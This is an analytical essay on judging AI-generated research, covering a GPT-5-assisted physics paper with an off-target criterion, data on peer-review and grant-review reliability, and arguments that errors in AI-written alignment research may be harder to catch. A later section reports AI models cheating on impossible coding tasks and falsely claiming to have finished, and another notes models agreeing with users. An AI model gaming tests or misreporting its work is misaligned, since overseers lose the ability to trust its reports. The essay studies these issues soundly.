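Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, tested how well several models understood physics using a 2014 paper he had co-written. The paper argued that nonlinear evolution would instantly entangle distant systems, meaning that their measurement results would become linked. Hsu recounts in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that GPT-5 summarised the paper perfectly and then proposed studying the problem with the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation. He says the model came up with the main idea of the new paper that resulted. Kajuri points out in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu had given the model a substantial hint by telling it to consider the state of the whole field.

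To develop the idea, Hsu had one model generate each step and another verify it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he worked with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final checks. Physics Letters B accepted the paper after peer review.

The criterion appears in Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*. Let H(x) be the ordinary Hamiltonian at the point x, and N(x) the added part that depends on the state. The two orders of pushing agree if, for every permitted state,

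[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

The square brackets denote the difference between applying two operators in one order and in the reverse order. If the difference is zero, the operators "commute". The expression δ_y N(x) is the change in the added term at x caused by a push at y, and ħ is a constant of nature. A linear theory has no N, so the criterion reduces to the familiar requirement that H(x) and H(y) commute.

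Hsu applied the criterion to three nonlinear theories. The first is a local theory like Weinberg's, in which the added term at a point x depends only on an average at x. It passes if operators at distant points commute, an assumption called microcausality. In the second theory, the term at x also depends on averages at other points, and the theory fails. The third, which David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had proposed, uses only averages at past points from which light could have reached x, and it also fails.

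The first result was awkward because physicists had rejected Weinberg's theory decades earlier for conflicting with relativity. Hsu argued that the theory does not actually pass, because microcausality breaks down when the evolution depends on the state.

### Why the criterion tests for locality

In December 2025, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim compared these three theories with linear ones in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*. He kept the structure of each Hamiltonian but replaced the average with an ordinary operator, which removes the dependence on the state. In the table of results, O and P are quantities such as the strength of a field, and ⟨O⟩ is the average value of O in the current state.

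| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | O(x): passes | ⟨O(x)⟩O(x): passes, assuming microcausality |
| Nonlocal | O(y)P(x): fails | ⟨O(y)⟩P(x): fails |

The criterion tests locality, because its verdict changes when a local theory is made nonlocal but never when a linear theory is made nonlinear. It gave the expected answer for two of the three nonlinear theories only because those two were also nonlocal. Like the scrambled sentence, the linear versions reveal this because they change only the property the criterion was meant to test. Hsu's paper did not apply the criterion to any nonlocal linear theory, so its readers never saw this comparison.

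The table depends on the entry for local nonlinear theories, whose verdict Hsu disputed. He argued mainly that when evolution depends on the state, operators that commute now are not guaranteed to commute later. Kajuri replies that this shows only that microcausality might fail, and he suspects that it holds. Diósi (2026) gives a proof that it does in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*. In the standard way of writing the equation, the field operators evolve under the ordinary Hamiltonian and the nonlinear term acts only on the state, so the operators continue to commute. A perturbation at y also leaves the average at x unchanged, so every term in the criterion vanishes and the local theory passes.

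Hsu had also appealed to his earlier result about instant entanglement. Diósi objects that the nonlinear term in that work was nonlocal, so the result does not apply to a local term.

Hsu's paper thus contains an ordinary mistake as well as a criterion that does not test what it was meant to test. Everyone expected Weinberg's theory to fail, but the criterion did not show that it does, so the paper reached that conclusion through a mistaken argument about microcausality.

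### What Alice does to Bob's particle

Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had found the real difficulty with Weinberg's theory by 1991. Oppenheim explains it with two people, Alice and Bob, who are far apart and share a pair of entangled particles. Measuring the spin of either particle gives up or down at random, but if Alice and Bob measure along the same direction, they always get opposite results.

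Suppose Bob's particle obeys a nonlinear law in which its Hamiltonian is proportional to its average spin, counting up as +1 and down as −1. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely, so the average and the Hamiltonian are both zero. Alice then measures her particle and finds it pointing up, which means Bob's must point down. His particle's average spin is now −1 and its Hamiltonian is no longer zero, so Alice has changed the law governing his particle instantly and from any distance.

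In this simplest version Bob would not notice, because a spin that points straight down stays there under the new Hamiltonian. To send a signal, Alice measures along a tilted direction. Bob's spin then points along that direction or opposite to it, depending on her result. The average has opposite signs in the two cases, so the nonlinear term rotates the spin in opposite directions around the vertical axis. The spin therefore gains a sideways component that points the same way in both cases. If they repeat this with many pairs, Bob finds a sideways average that would have been zero if Alice had done nothing. In standard quantum mechanics the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state, and the two cases always cancel.

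The argument needs both entanglement and a measurement. GPT-5's criterion compares two orders of smooth evolution and includes neither, so a theory can pass it and still let Alice signal faster than light.

Oppenheim and Diósi draw different conclusions from this. Oppenheim says that Weinberg's theory violates the symmetry at the heart of relativity, so a criterion that lets it pass has failed. Diósi says that the theory's predictions do not depend on the slicing, as the criterion indicates, but that the theory allows faster-than-light influence when a measurement changes the state. On Diósi's view, "conflicts with relativity" covers two faults, and the criterion correctly tests for one of them. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for grading the criterion, which gives a usable test to someone who asked only about slicing but doesn't explain why physicists reject nonlinear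 quantum mechanics.

### Who noticed the problem?

Peer review did not catch the problem, although at least one referee seems to have read the paper with some care. The notes to *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode about the project on Hsu's podcast Manifold, describe the Kaplan–Rajendran example as "referee-driven".

Oppenheim did not see the problem immediately either. When he published his post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he thought the mathematics was fine and the paper merely unnecessary, because Gisin and Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. Two days later, he added that the criterion tested the wrong thing. He knew the subject well and was already unimpressed by the paper, so his delay is a good indication of how convincing a formalism can be even when it tests the wrong thing. Research on how irrelevant mathematics affects readers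 is consistent with this.

The AI models that Oppenheim tried did worse. Gemini 3.0 called the paper a breakthrough until he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did point out that the paper added nothing new. But Oppenheim reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw in the criterion when he asked them to review the paper, and recognised it only when he prompted them explicitly. This was an informal test on a single paper, and he does not say how often he repeated it. The models' later agreement is weak evidence that they understood the objection, since language models tend to agree with their users.

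Those models are now a year old. Later tests used other papers and mostly looked for other kinds of error. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, gave several models four published economic theory papers containing errors he had helped identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro did best. In several cases it identified the relevant flaw from a single prompt, and it built valid counterexamples and corrected proofs. Still, Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Some models may also have seen the corrections in their training data. The results suggest that locating an error was harder for the models than doing the mathematics afterwards, but the evidence is not strong, because the test used only four papers, all of which Toda knew well.

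Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An off-target criterion is similar in that the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. Nothing in Hsu's equations looked wrong, but they left out entanglement and measurement. The similarity is loose, however, because a missing detail in a psychology paper is much smaller than a missing idea.

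Hsu's generate-and-verify procedure has a similar limit. A second model can catch a slip in algebra or a false claim about the literature, but if it receives the same question and proposed method, it may check every step without checking whether the method fits the question. Hsu did not present the procedure as foolproof, and The Decoder quotes his warning that non-experts who use AI in frontier research are likely to produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

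### Hsu's defence of the criterion

In a comment under Oppenheim's post, Hsu pointed out that the Kaplan–Rajendran theory fails the criterion. Kaplan and Rajendran had designed their theory so that no influence travels faster than light, and Hsu understood them to believe that the argument of Gisin and Polchinski does not apply to it. If they are right, the criterion excludes a theory that the older argument does not, and may be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Hsu added that another approach was worth trying because physicists still propose nonlinear theories and conclusive proofs of impossibility are rare.

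This is a reasonable defence. Kajuri calls the exclusion of the Kaplan–Rajendran theory potentially the paper's most important result. He also separates two kinds of nonlocality. In one, the operator involves several points, so the commutator in the criterion does not vanish. In the other, only the average that multiplies the operator involves several points. The commutator then vanishes, and the theory fails because of the δ terms, which are the part of the criterion that goes beyond the linear case. These terms can reveal a nonlocality that is hard to see in the Hamiltonian.

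But excluding the Kaplan–Rajendran theory does not show that the criterion detects nonlinearity, because the theory's linear counterpart fails too. Oppenheim also argues that Gisin's and Polchinski's arguments apply to the nonlinear theory after all. If he is right, the criterion excludes nothing new among these examples, though it might still offer an independent reason to reject the theory.

Kajuri also objects that the criterion might have no well-defined equation to apply to. In the 1990s Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that, in more than two spacetime dimensions, even the simplest quantum field generally cannot evolve between arbitrary slices in the way the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation requires. Hsu replied that this difficulty concerns evolution over large distances, while the criterion needs only tiny pushes. Kajuri asked Varadarajan, who answered that the tiny pushes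 are themselves ill-defined. The exchange under Kajuri's post ended with a suggestion, which Kajuri found plausible, that a version of the criterion might survive in a theory that leaves out the finest details of the field.

Other physicists have found a modest use for such a condition. In *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, Fedida and Kent (2026) propose a nonlinear theory in which quantum matter produces a classical gravitational field. They agree with Oppenheim and Diósi that the condition depends on locality, and they check that their own theory satisfies it. In their theory, a measurement by Alice affects the state that matters for Bob only after light from her could have reached him. They argue that this prevents faster-than-light signalling. If it does, whether a nonlinear theory conflicts with relativity also depends on how a measurement changes distant states.

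The mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the paper nonsense in *Theoretical Physics Slop*. That is too harsh for the criterion, which is a sensible condition for a physicist to check when proposing a nonlinear theory. But the criterion does not determine when dependence on the state breaks relativity, which was its purpose according to the paper's abstract.

### Why proof checkers do not remove the problem

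Lean and similar programs check whether a conclusion follows from the definitions and premises in a file. The file does not contain the informal question that prompted those definitions. If a theorist defines an agent as anything that maximises some utility function, Lean will correctly accept a proof that a rock is an agent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that acceptance by a proof checker does not establish that the encoded statement faithfully interprets the informal one.

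A proof checker helps with some kinds of emptiness. A theorist can prove in Lean that at least one thing satisfies her definition and at least one does not, which rules out definitions that cover everything or nothing. She also has to state every premise, so a critic can search the list for the disputed conclusion, though the critic has to recognise it even if it appears under another name. People still have to judge whether a definition captures the intended property or merely renames it.

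If Hsu had formalized his argument in Lean, he would have had to prove that microcausality breaks down. For the local theory he would probably have got stuck, because Diósi proved the opposite, so a proof checker could have exposed the ordinary mistake. It would also have accepted a correct theorem that local nonlinear theories pass the criterion. A reader who knew the work of Gisin and Polchinski might have found that theorem suspicious, but Lean would not have flagged it.

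Even in pure mathematics, a formal statement can differ from the question it is meant to capture. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem from a website that collects the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site's statement of the problem was vague. A user named Barreto, working with GPT-5.2 Pro, obtained a solution to one version, but nobody was sure that Erdős had intended that version. Lean could certify a proof of each version, but people had to decide which one was the problem. Participants in the site's forum agreed on what the problem should say, and the AI then solved that version too, with a proof in Lean.

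They could agree fairly quickly because they shared a good sense of what would make the problem interesting. People who ask what an agent is lack that shared sense, and much of their work is looking for the right statement. Tests of mathematical ability usually leave this work out. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each, and verified every solution formally. The paper says that the test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them.

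## How reliable are experts when they judge research?

A proof checker can't check whether a definition fits the question, so evaluators have to ask people who know the subject. The accuracy of these experts is hard to measure because most research has no answer key. Researchers who study peer review usually measure agreement instead, by giving the same work to several experts and comparing their verdicts. Experts who agree can all be wrong, but if one committee accepts a paper and an equally qualified committee rejects it, one of them has made a mistake, unless the paper was so borderline that either decision was reasonable.

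### Two committees for the same papers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has run this experiment twice. In 2014 its programme chairs chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. As the chairs, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 166 papers went through the whole process:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
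|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Both rejected about three-quarters of what they read, so they would have disagreed on only 39% of the papers if they had decided at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

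The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% if decisions had been random, for a kappa of about 0.34. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 51%, compared with 77% if decisions had been random. These results were nearly the same as in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier.

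Reviewers found it especially hard to agree on the best papers. One committee chose 29 of the 882 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have overlapped on about one.

After announcing the decisions, the chairs showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about the 203 disputed papers, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. Another 45% stood by their own committee's decision, and only 7% thought the other committee had been right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. These cases are the most worrying for anyone who relies on expert review, because they had little to do with taste. Unanimity doesn't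 offer much protection either, since for 24 papers everyone on one committee wanted to accept and everyone on the other wanted to reject.

The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors answered only the more favourable set of reviews. But this happened with 50 papers, and the conference accepted only two of them. In a separate survey, the chairs asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together. The co-authors disagreed about which paper was better roughly a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than any reviewer.

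### Did the scores predict citations?

Cortes and Lawrence also tried to work out where the 2014 disagreements came from. They split the score that reviewer j gave to paper i into three parts:

score = f_i + b_j + e_ij

Here f_i is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b_j is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and e_ij is the reviewer's private opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. A prejudice that every reviewer shared would also be part of f, so Cortes and Lawrence's name for it, "objective quality", is too generous. They make a similar point with the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references, and so would agree perfectly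 but choose badly.

To check the scores against something outside the review process, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

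That may be right, but these correlations don't establish it. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores usually weakens a correlation. Citations also reflect popularity, not just quality, and reviewers weren't asked to predict them when giving the main score. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about potential impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations for accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also found easier to use.

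Funding agencies have similar trouble distinguishing among top-rated proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which projects with worse review scores produced fewer citations and patents. A reanalysis found that the scores were informative only for the top 2%. From there to the top 20%, the usual cutoff for funding, they predicted almost nothing.

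### Agreement among grant reviewers

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They estimated the agreement between reviewers at zero. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

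Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it didn't make different panels agree more. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.08 for reviewers working alone. After panel discussions, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. An evaluator who lets experts talk until they agree may therefore get a confident verdict that a second group would not share.

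There is a good objection to the estimate of zero. The NIH had funded all 25 applications, so even the worst of them was probably quite good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) explain in *When zero may not be zero* why this matters. They define the reliability of an average of n reviewers as

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ² is how much the proposals truly differ in the eyes of reviewers, and σ² is how much reviewers of the same proposal differ. If all the proposals are about equally good, τ² is close to zero and so is the reliability, even if the reviewers are as careful as ever.

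Erosheva and colleagues then looked at the full range of applications to the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 and 0.37 respectively, and that of three reviewers together was 0.61 and 0.64. When they kept only the better-scoring part of the same applications, the estimate fell to zero unless they included roughly the top 70%. This somewhat overstates the effect, because they selected the best proposals using the same scores whose agreement they were measuring. But it shows that the result of Pier and colleagues doesn't mean grant review is a lottery. Reviewers can separate good proposals from bad ones fairly well, but have much more trouble separating good from excellent.

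Anyone who evaluates AI research assistants will face the same problem. Once a filter has removed the obvious nonsense, the remaining answers will be similar in quality, and experts will appear to agree much less than before.

In two studies of grant review, reviewers with more subject knowledge agreed with each other no more than other reviewers did. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), used data on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an application's topic disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had predicted that they would agree more. These specialists may have noticed difficulties that generalists overlooked, or they may have received the most complicated applications. An earlier study, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*,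 found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed no better on whether an application deserved funding than pairs with less.

The reliability of a single Norwegian reviewer's rating was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. To reach 0.75, which statisticians often call good, a funder would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. Training reviewers to be less harsh or less lenient would barely help, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from the application itself or from how a particular reviewer reacted to it. Reviewers disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences, although the gap was modest and nearly all the data for this comparison came from a single funder. If the pattern holds elsewhere, reviewers will probably disagree more about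 conceptual questions, which have more in common with the humanities.

### How can agreement be negative?

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a package of instructions and analysis tools improved AI research plans. The researchers work at AIPOCH, the company whose package was tested. Six language models produced 21 plans for using public gene-activity data to predict which lung-cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. Two experts scored every plan from 1 to 7 without knowing how the models had produced it. Plans made with the package averaged 5.50, and the others averaged 5.11. But the two experts' scores agreed no better than chance, with an intraclass correlation of −0.15.

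A negative number seems to mean that the experts were worse than useless, but it can arise quite innocently. In its simplest form for two experts, the intraclass correlation is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

B is twice the variance of the plans' average scores, and W is half the average squared difference between the two experts' scores for the same plan. If all the plans were equally good, noise in the experts' scores would still make the plans' averages differ a little, and B would be about as large as W. The formula subtracts W to remove this effect. In a small sample, however, the averages sometimes differ by less than expected from noise alone, which makes the result negative.

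Here are two invented sets of four plans, each with scores from two experts:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar plans | 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 6 | −0.5 |
| Varied plans | 1 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 5 and 6 | 7 and 6 | 0.92 |

The experts never differ by more than one point in either set. With the varied plans, one point is trivial, and the experts clearly agree about which plans are good. With the similar plans, one point is as large as any difference between the plans, so the scores don't rank them usefully. Hesselberg and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The funder whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest reliability, because it gave nearly all its applications similar marks.

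Agreement can also be negative because two judges have opposite tastes, for example if one likes technical detail and the other finds it distracting. With only 21 plans, an estimate of −0.15 is too uncertain to suggest this. The estimate is also closer to the NIH study's zero than it looks, because the method used in that study cannot give a negative value and gives exactly zero whenever the averages vary less than the noise.

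The low agreement undermines the comparison AIPOCH wanted to make. The two experts differed by 0.67 points on a typical plan, while the package seemed to add only 0.39. Yao and colleagues accept this and call their result exploratory. More experts would have helped, and adding a few clearly bad or clearly excellent plans would have shown whether the experts could recognise a large difference.

### The nonsense math effect

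Disagreement among judges shows that their judgments are noisy. Averaging over more judges reduces that noise, but not a bias that most of them share. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports one such bias. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science, where he thought people often used equations only to look impressive.

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online. All had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research, though only 12% had a doctorate. Each read two abstracts from good journals, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about the effect of a criminal record on job applications. They rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original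 abstract mentioned sequential effects, and the symbols in the equation didn't stand for anything.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gains were statistically significant for people from the humanities, social science and "other" fields. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred, so experience of reading research did not protect them. A degree in a mathematical field apparently did protect people, although Eriksson didn't test whether the mathematics itself was the reason. Weisberg and colleagues similarly found in 2008 that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations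 more satisfying to ordinary readers but not to neuroscientists.

The effect is small, and an experiment with two abstracts and one equation is weak evidence of how a specialist reads a whole paper. Mathematical training helps people recognise meaningless equations, but they may still miss meaningful mathematics that addresses the wrong question. Eriksson's equation was meaningless in its context, so anyone who tried to connect it to the abstract would have failed. GPT-5's criterion for quantum mechanics was meaningful and well-formed, but it tested the wrong property, and even Oppenheim did not see this at first.

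### When can experts trust their intuition?

Some experts are extremely good at quick judgments. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had studied different kinds of experts. Klein had studied firefighters who sensed that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on confident experts who predicted badly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular, so that the signs an expert can see are reliably linked to what happens later. The expert also needs long practice with prompt and clear feedback to learn which signs matter. Chess meets both conditions, unlike picking shares or predicting politics decades ahead, where long experience mostly makes people more confident. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether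 the conditions hold.

Some parts of conceptual research meet these conditions. Certain faults recur in every subject and look much the same each time, such as a definition that covers everything, a word that changes its meaning partway through an argument, or a premise that already contains the conclusion. Feedback on them can be immediate. If a definition of "agent" includes rocks, a colleague can point this out, and the author will usually see the problem. A philosopher who has spent years in seminars has had thousands of such corrections, so her feeling that something is wrong with an argument deserves some weight even before she can say what it is.

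Judging whether a new concept will be fruitful is much harder. There are few cases to learn from, and each is different. Feedback can take decades, as it did with Turing's machines, and for some conceptual questions nobody may ever learn whether the favoured answer was right. Researchers do get prompt reactions from colleagues, but these teach them to predict what their colleagues will approve of, which is a different skill. Learning this way would produce experts who agree with their own school and disagree with others, somewhat like the NIH panels.

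Kahneman and Klein also observed that the same professional can be skilled at one task and have no skill at another. Evaluators should therefore, where possible, ask experts narrow questions such as "Does this definition count anything it shouldn't?" rather than broad ones such as "Is this an important contribution?" But someone eventually has to answer the broad questions too.

### Are errors in AI-written research harder to catch?

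Peer reviewers learned their trade on papers by people. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that research by AI systems will be harder to judge. They are concerned with plans to let AI systems do most alignment research, ending in an overall assessment of whether the next system is safe. The argument runs as follows:

1. Alignment research contains many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.
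2. AI systems that learn from this judgment will make errors that people tend to miss.
3. Compared with human errors, these will be even harder to find, for five reasons: selection for approval, unfamiliar mistakes, correlated errors, volume, and arguments that people can't follow.
4. Other sciences recover from such errors by trying again, but in alignment the error may come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

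So a safety assessment could convince everyone and still be badly wrong, even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone.

The NeurIPS experiments are weaker support for the first step than they might seem. They show that reviewers' judgments are noisy, but a flaw shared by all reviewers would have led the two committees to agree. Biases that push people in one direction, such as the nonsense math effect, and historical mistakes, such as the aether, are better evidence.

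Bowkis and colleagues list selection for approval first. Suppose that an AI system makes 100 conspicuous errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle errors, of which they catch 10%. Training then removes every kind of error that the reviewers caught, leaving 10 conspicuous errors and 90 subtle ones. In the next round, reviewers would catch 9 of each, or 18 out of 100, whereas at first they caught half. The remaining errors are much harder to catch, but there are fewer of them, so 82 get past the reviewers instead of 100. The research has improved in this simple case, but reviewers who now find few errors may wrongly conclude that few exist. The result is worse if training also teaches the system to make its errors look more convincing, which Bowkis and colleagues consider possible. Human researchers also want approval, since their careers depend on it, so AI systems differ from them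 in degree.

Unfamiliar mistakes are a less certain problem. In one example from the paper, an AI researcher tests whether a model will deceive people and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, but odd mistakes can be easy to notice, and reviewers could quickly learn to look for this one. Clues that people cannot see are a more serious problem. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight traces, so information may leak to them in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

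Correlated errors matter most when someone combines many results. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is at least 10%, no matter how many more such papers are added. The combined assessment can therefore be far too confident even if the reasoning in each paper is sound.

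The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems share more errors than human scientists do. Oppenheim tried three models from different companies, and all of them missed the flaw in GPT-5's criterion. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, however, the other systems caught most of the planted errors that the best system missed. Human researchers also share errors, as when a generation of physicists believed in the aether.

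AI systems can write more papers than people have time to read, and hurried reviewers miss more. Reviewing at NeurIPS did not become less consistent while submissions grew more than fivefold, but the conference could recruit reviewers from the same growing field that produced the papers. It had about 1,500 reviewers in 2014 and more than 8,000 in 2021. An increase in AI-written papers would not bring new human reviewers with it.

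The last reason, that people cannot follow some arguments, is mostly about the future and depends on the kind of question. People can rely on a proof that is too long for anyone to read if a program has checked it and they understand what it proves. A conceptual argument that uses unfamiliar ideas has no such check, so people would have to trust it or do without it. They could reasonably do without it, but they would lose a lot if it were correct.

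Some of this is already visible in tasks with clear answers. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. They add that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Their paper includes no experiment comparing how often reviewers catch human and AI errors, so the claim that AI errors are harder to catch remains a reasonable prediction. The final step of the argument is also specific to safety. If an AI system gives a wrong account of fairness or agency, researchers can usually discover it later and try again.

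### Grounds for optimism

Science has made enormous progress even though individual scientists often judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and attribute the progress to repeated testing. Noisy judging may also help, because it gives good work several chances. If each committee accepts a good paper only half the time, the paper has a 7 in 8 chance of being accepted within three attempts. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared elsewhere, often at a leading conference. They argue that if reviewers are bound to make errors, they should make different ones, because otherwise a certain kind of paper would be rejected everywhere. An AI judge that every journal used would remove this protection, even if it was more accurate than the average reviewer.

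Conceptual work can improve through repeated criticism too. I. J. Good refuted Nicod's claim about black crows with an imaginary case and some arithmetic. But this kind of correction requires an argument that the other side accepts, and many philosophical disputes have gone on for centuries without one.

Carlsmith's main reason for hope is that research that can be checked by experiment might help people judge research that can't. He expects AI systems to become good at ordinary experimental work first, partly because companies have strong commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate it. People could then use large amounts of this work to study how AI systems behave when nobody can grade them. For example, suppose people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. They could train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does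 well, that is some evidence that a model trained on both levels would do well on the third. Researchers could also use questions whose answers they already know to test methods for supervising AI systems, and look inside the models for signs of dishonesty.

This plan is sensible, but it has a gap for conceptual questions. A model might learn to give good answers or answers that look good to people. These differ only on questions that people judge badly, so success on questions that people grade correctly doesn't show which one the model has learned. Experiments on problems with known answers can narrow the gap if researchers deliberately choose graders who make mistakes, for instance by asking non-experts to grade work that experts can check afterwards. But philosophers judging a new concept may not make the same kinds of mistakes as beginners judging physics. Carlsmith himself thinks that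 automated research could fail in several ways, and that progress on evaluation may come too late.

Another hope is that experts agree more about arguments than about conclusions. Cooper and colleagues base their dataset on this idea, and it fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since people get better feedback on whether an objection works than on whether a theory is true. The evidence from grant review is discouraging, as Pier and colleagues found no more agreement in reviewers' written critiques than in their scores. But those reviewers chose which strengths and weaknesses to write about, so two who mentioned different flaws might still have agreed about each one if someone had pointed it out.

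Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would test part of their own argument. One team would instruct an AI system to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI help. The errors that survived would show which kinds people miss and which review methods catch the most. Planted errors may differ from the ones that training produces by accident, but the experimenters would have a list of the mistakes reviewers should have found, which peer review almost never provides.

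## What have studies of AI-generated research found?

Since 2024, several groups have asked experts to judge AI-generated ideas and papers, or have compared AI systems' results with results people had already reached. Nearly all the research they evaluated was empirical, and much of it was about AI itself. An experiment could therefore eventually show whether an idea worked, which isn't possible for conceptual questions. The studies are still useful here, partly because one pair compared expert opinion of proposals with expert opinion of the finished work.

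### Do experts rate AI ideas above human ideas?

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one research idea each. The ideas had to be about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model, and fit one of seven topics, such as mathematics or factual accuracy. For each human idea, a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, supplied an idea on the same topic.

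The program searched for related papers and then wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were left after it removed near-duplicates. It expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament, in which Claude repeatedly picked the better of two. Si also chose a set of ideas by hand from the program's output, to estimate how good the program's ideas could be with a better ranking.

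All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing their source, and gave scores from 1 to 10:

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas that Si selected |
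|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
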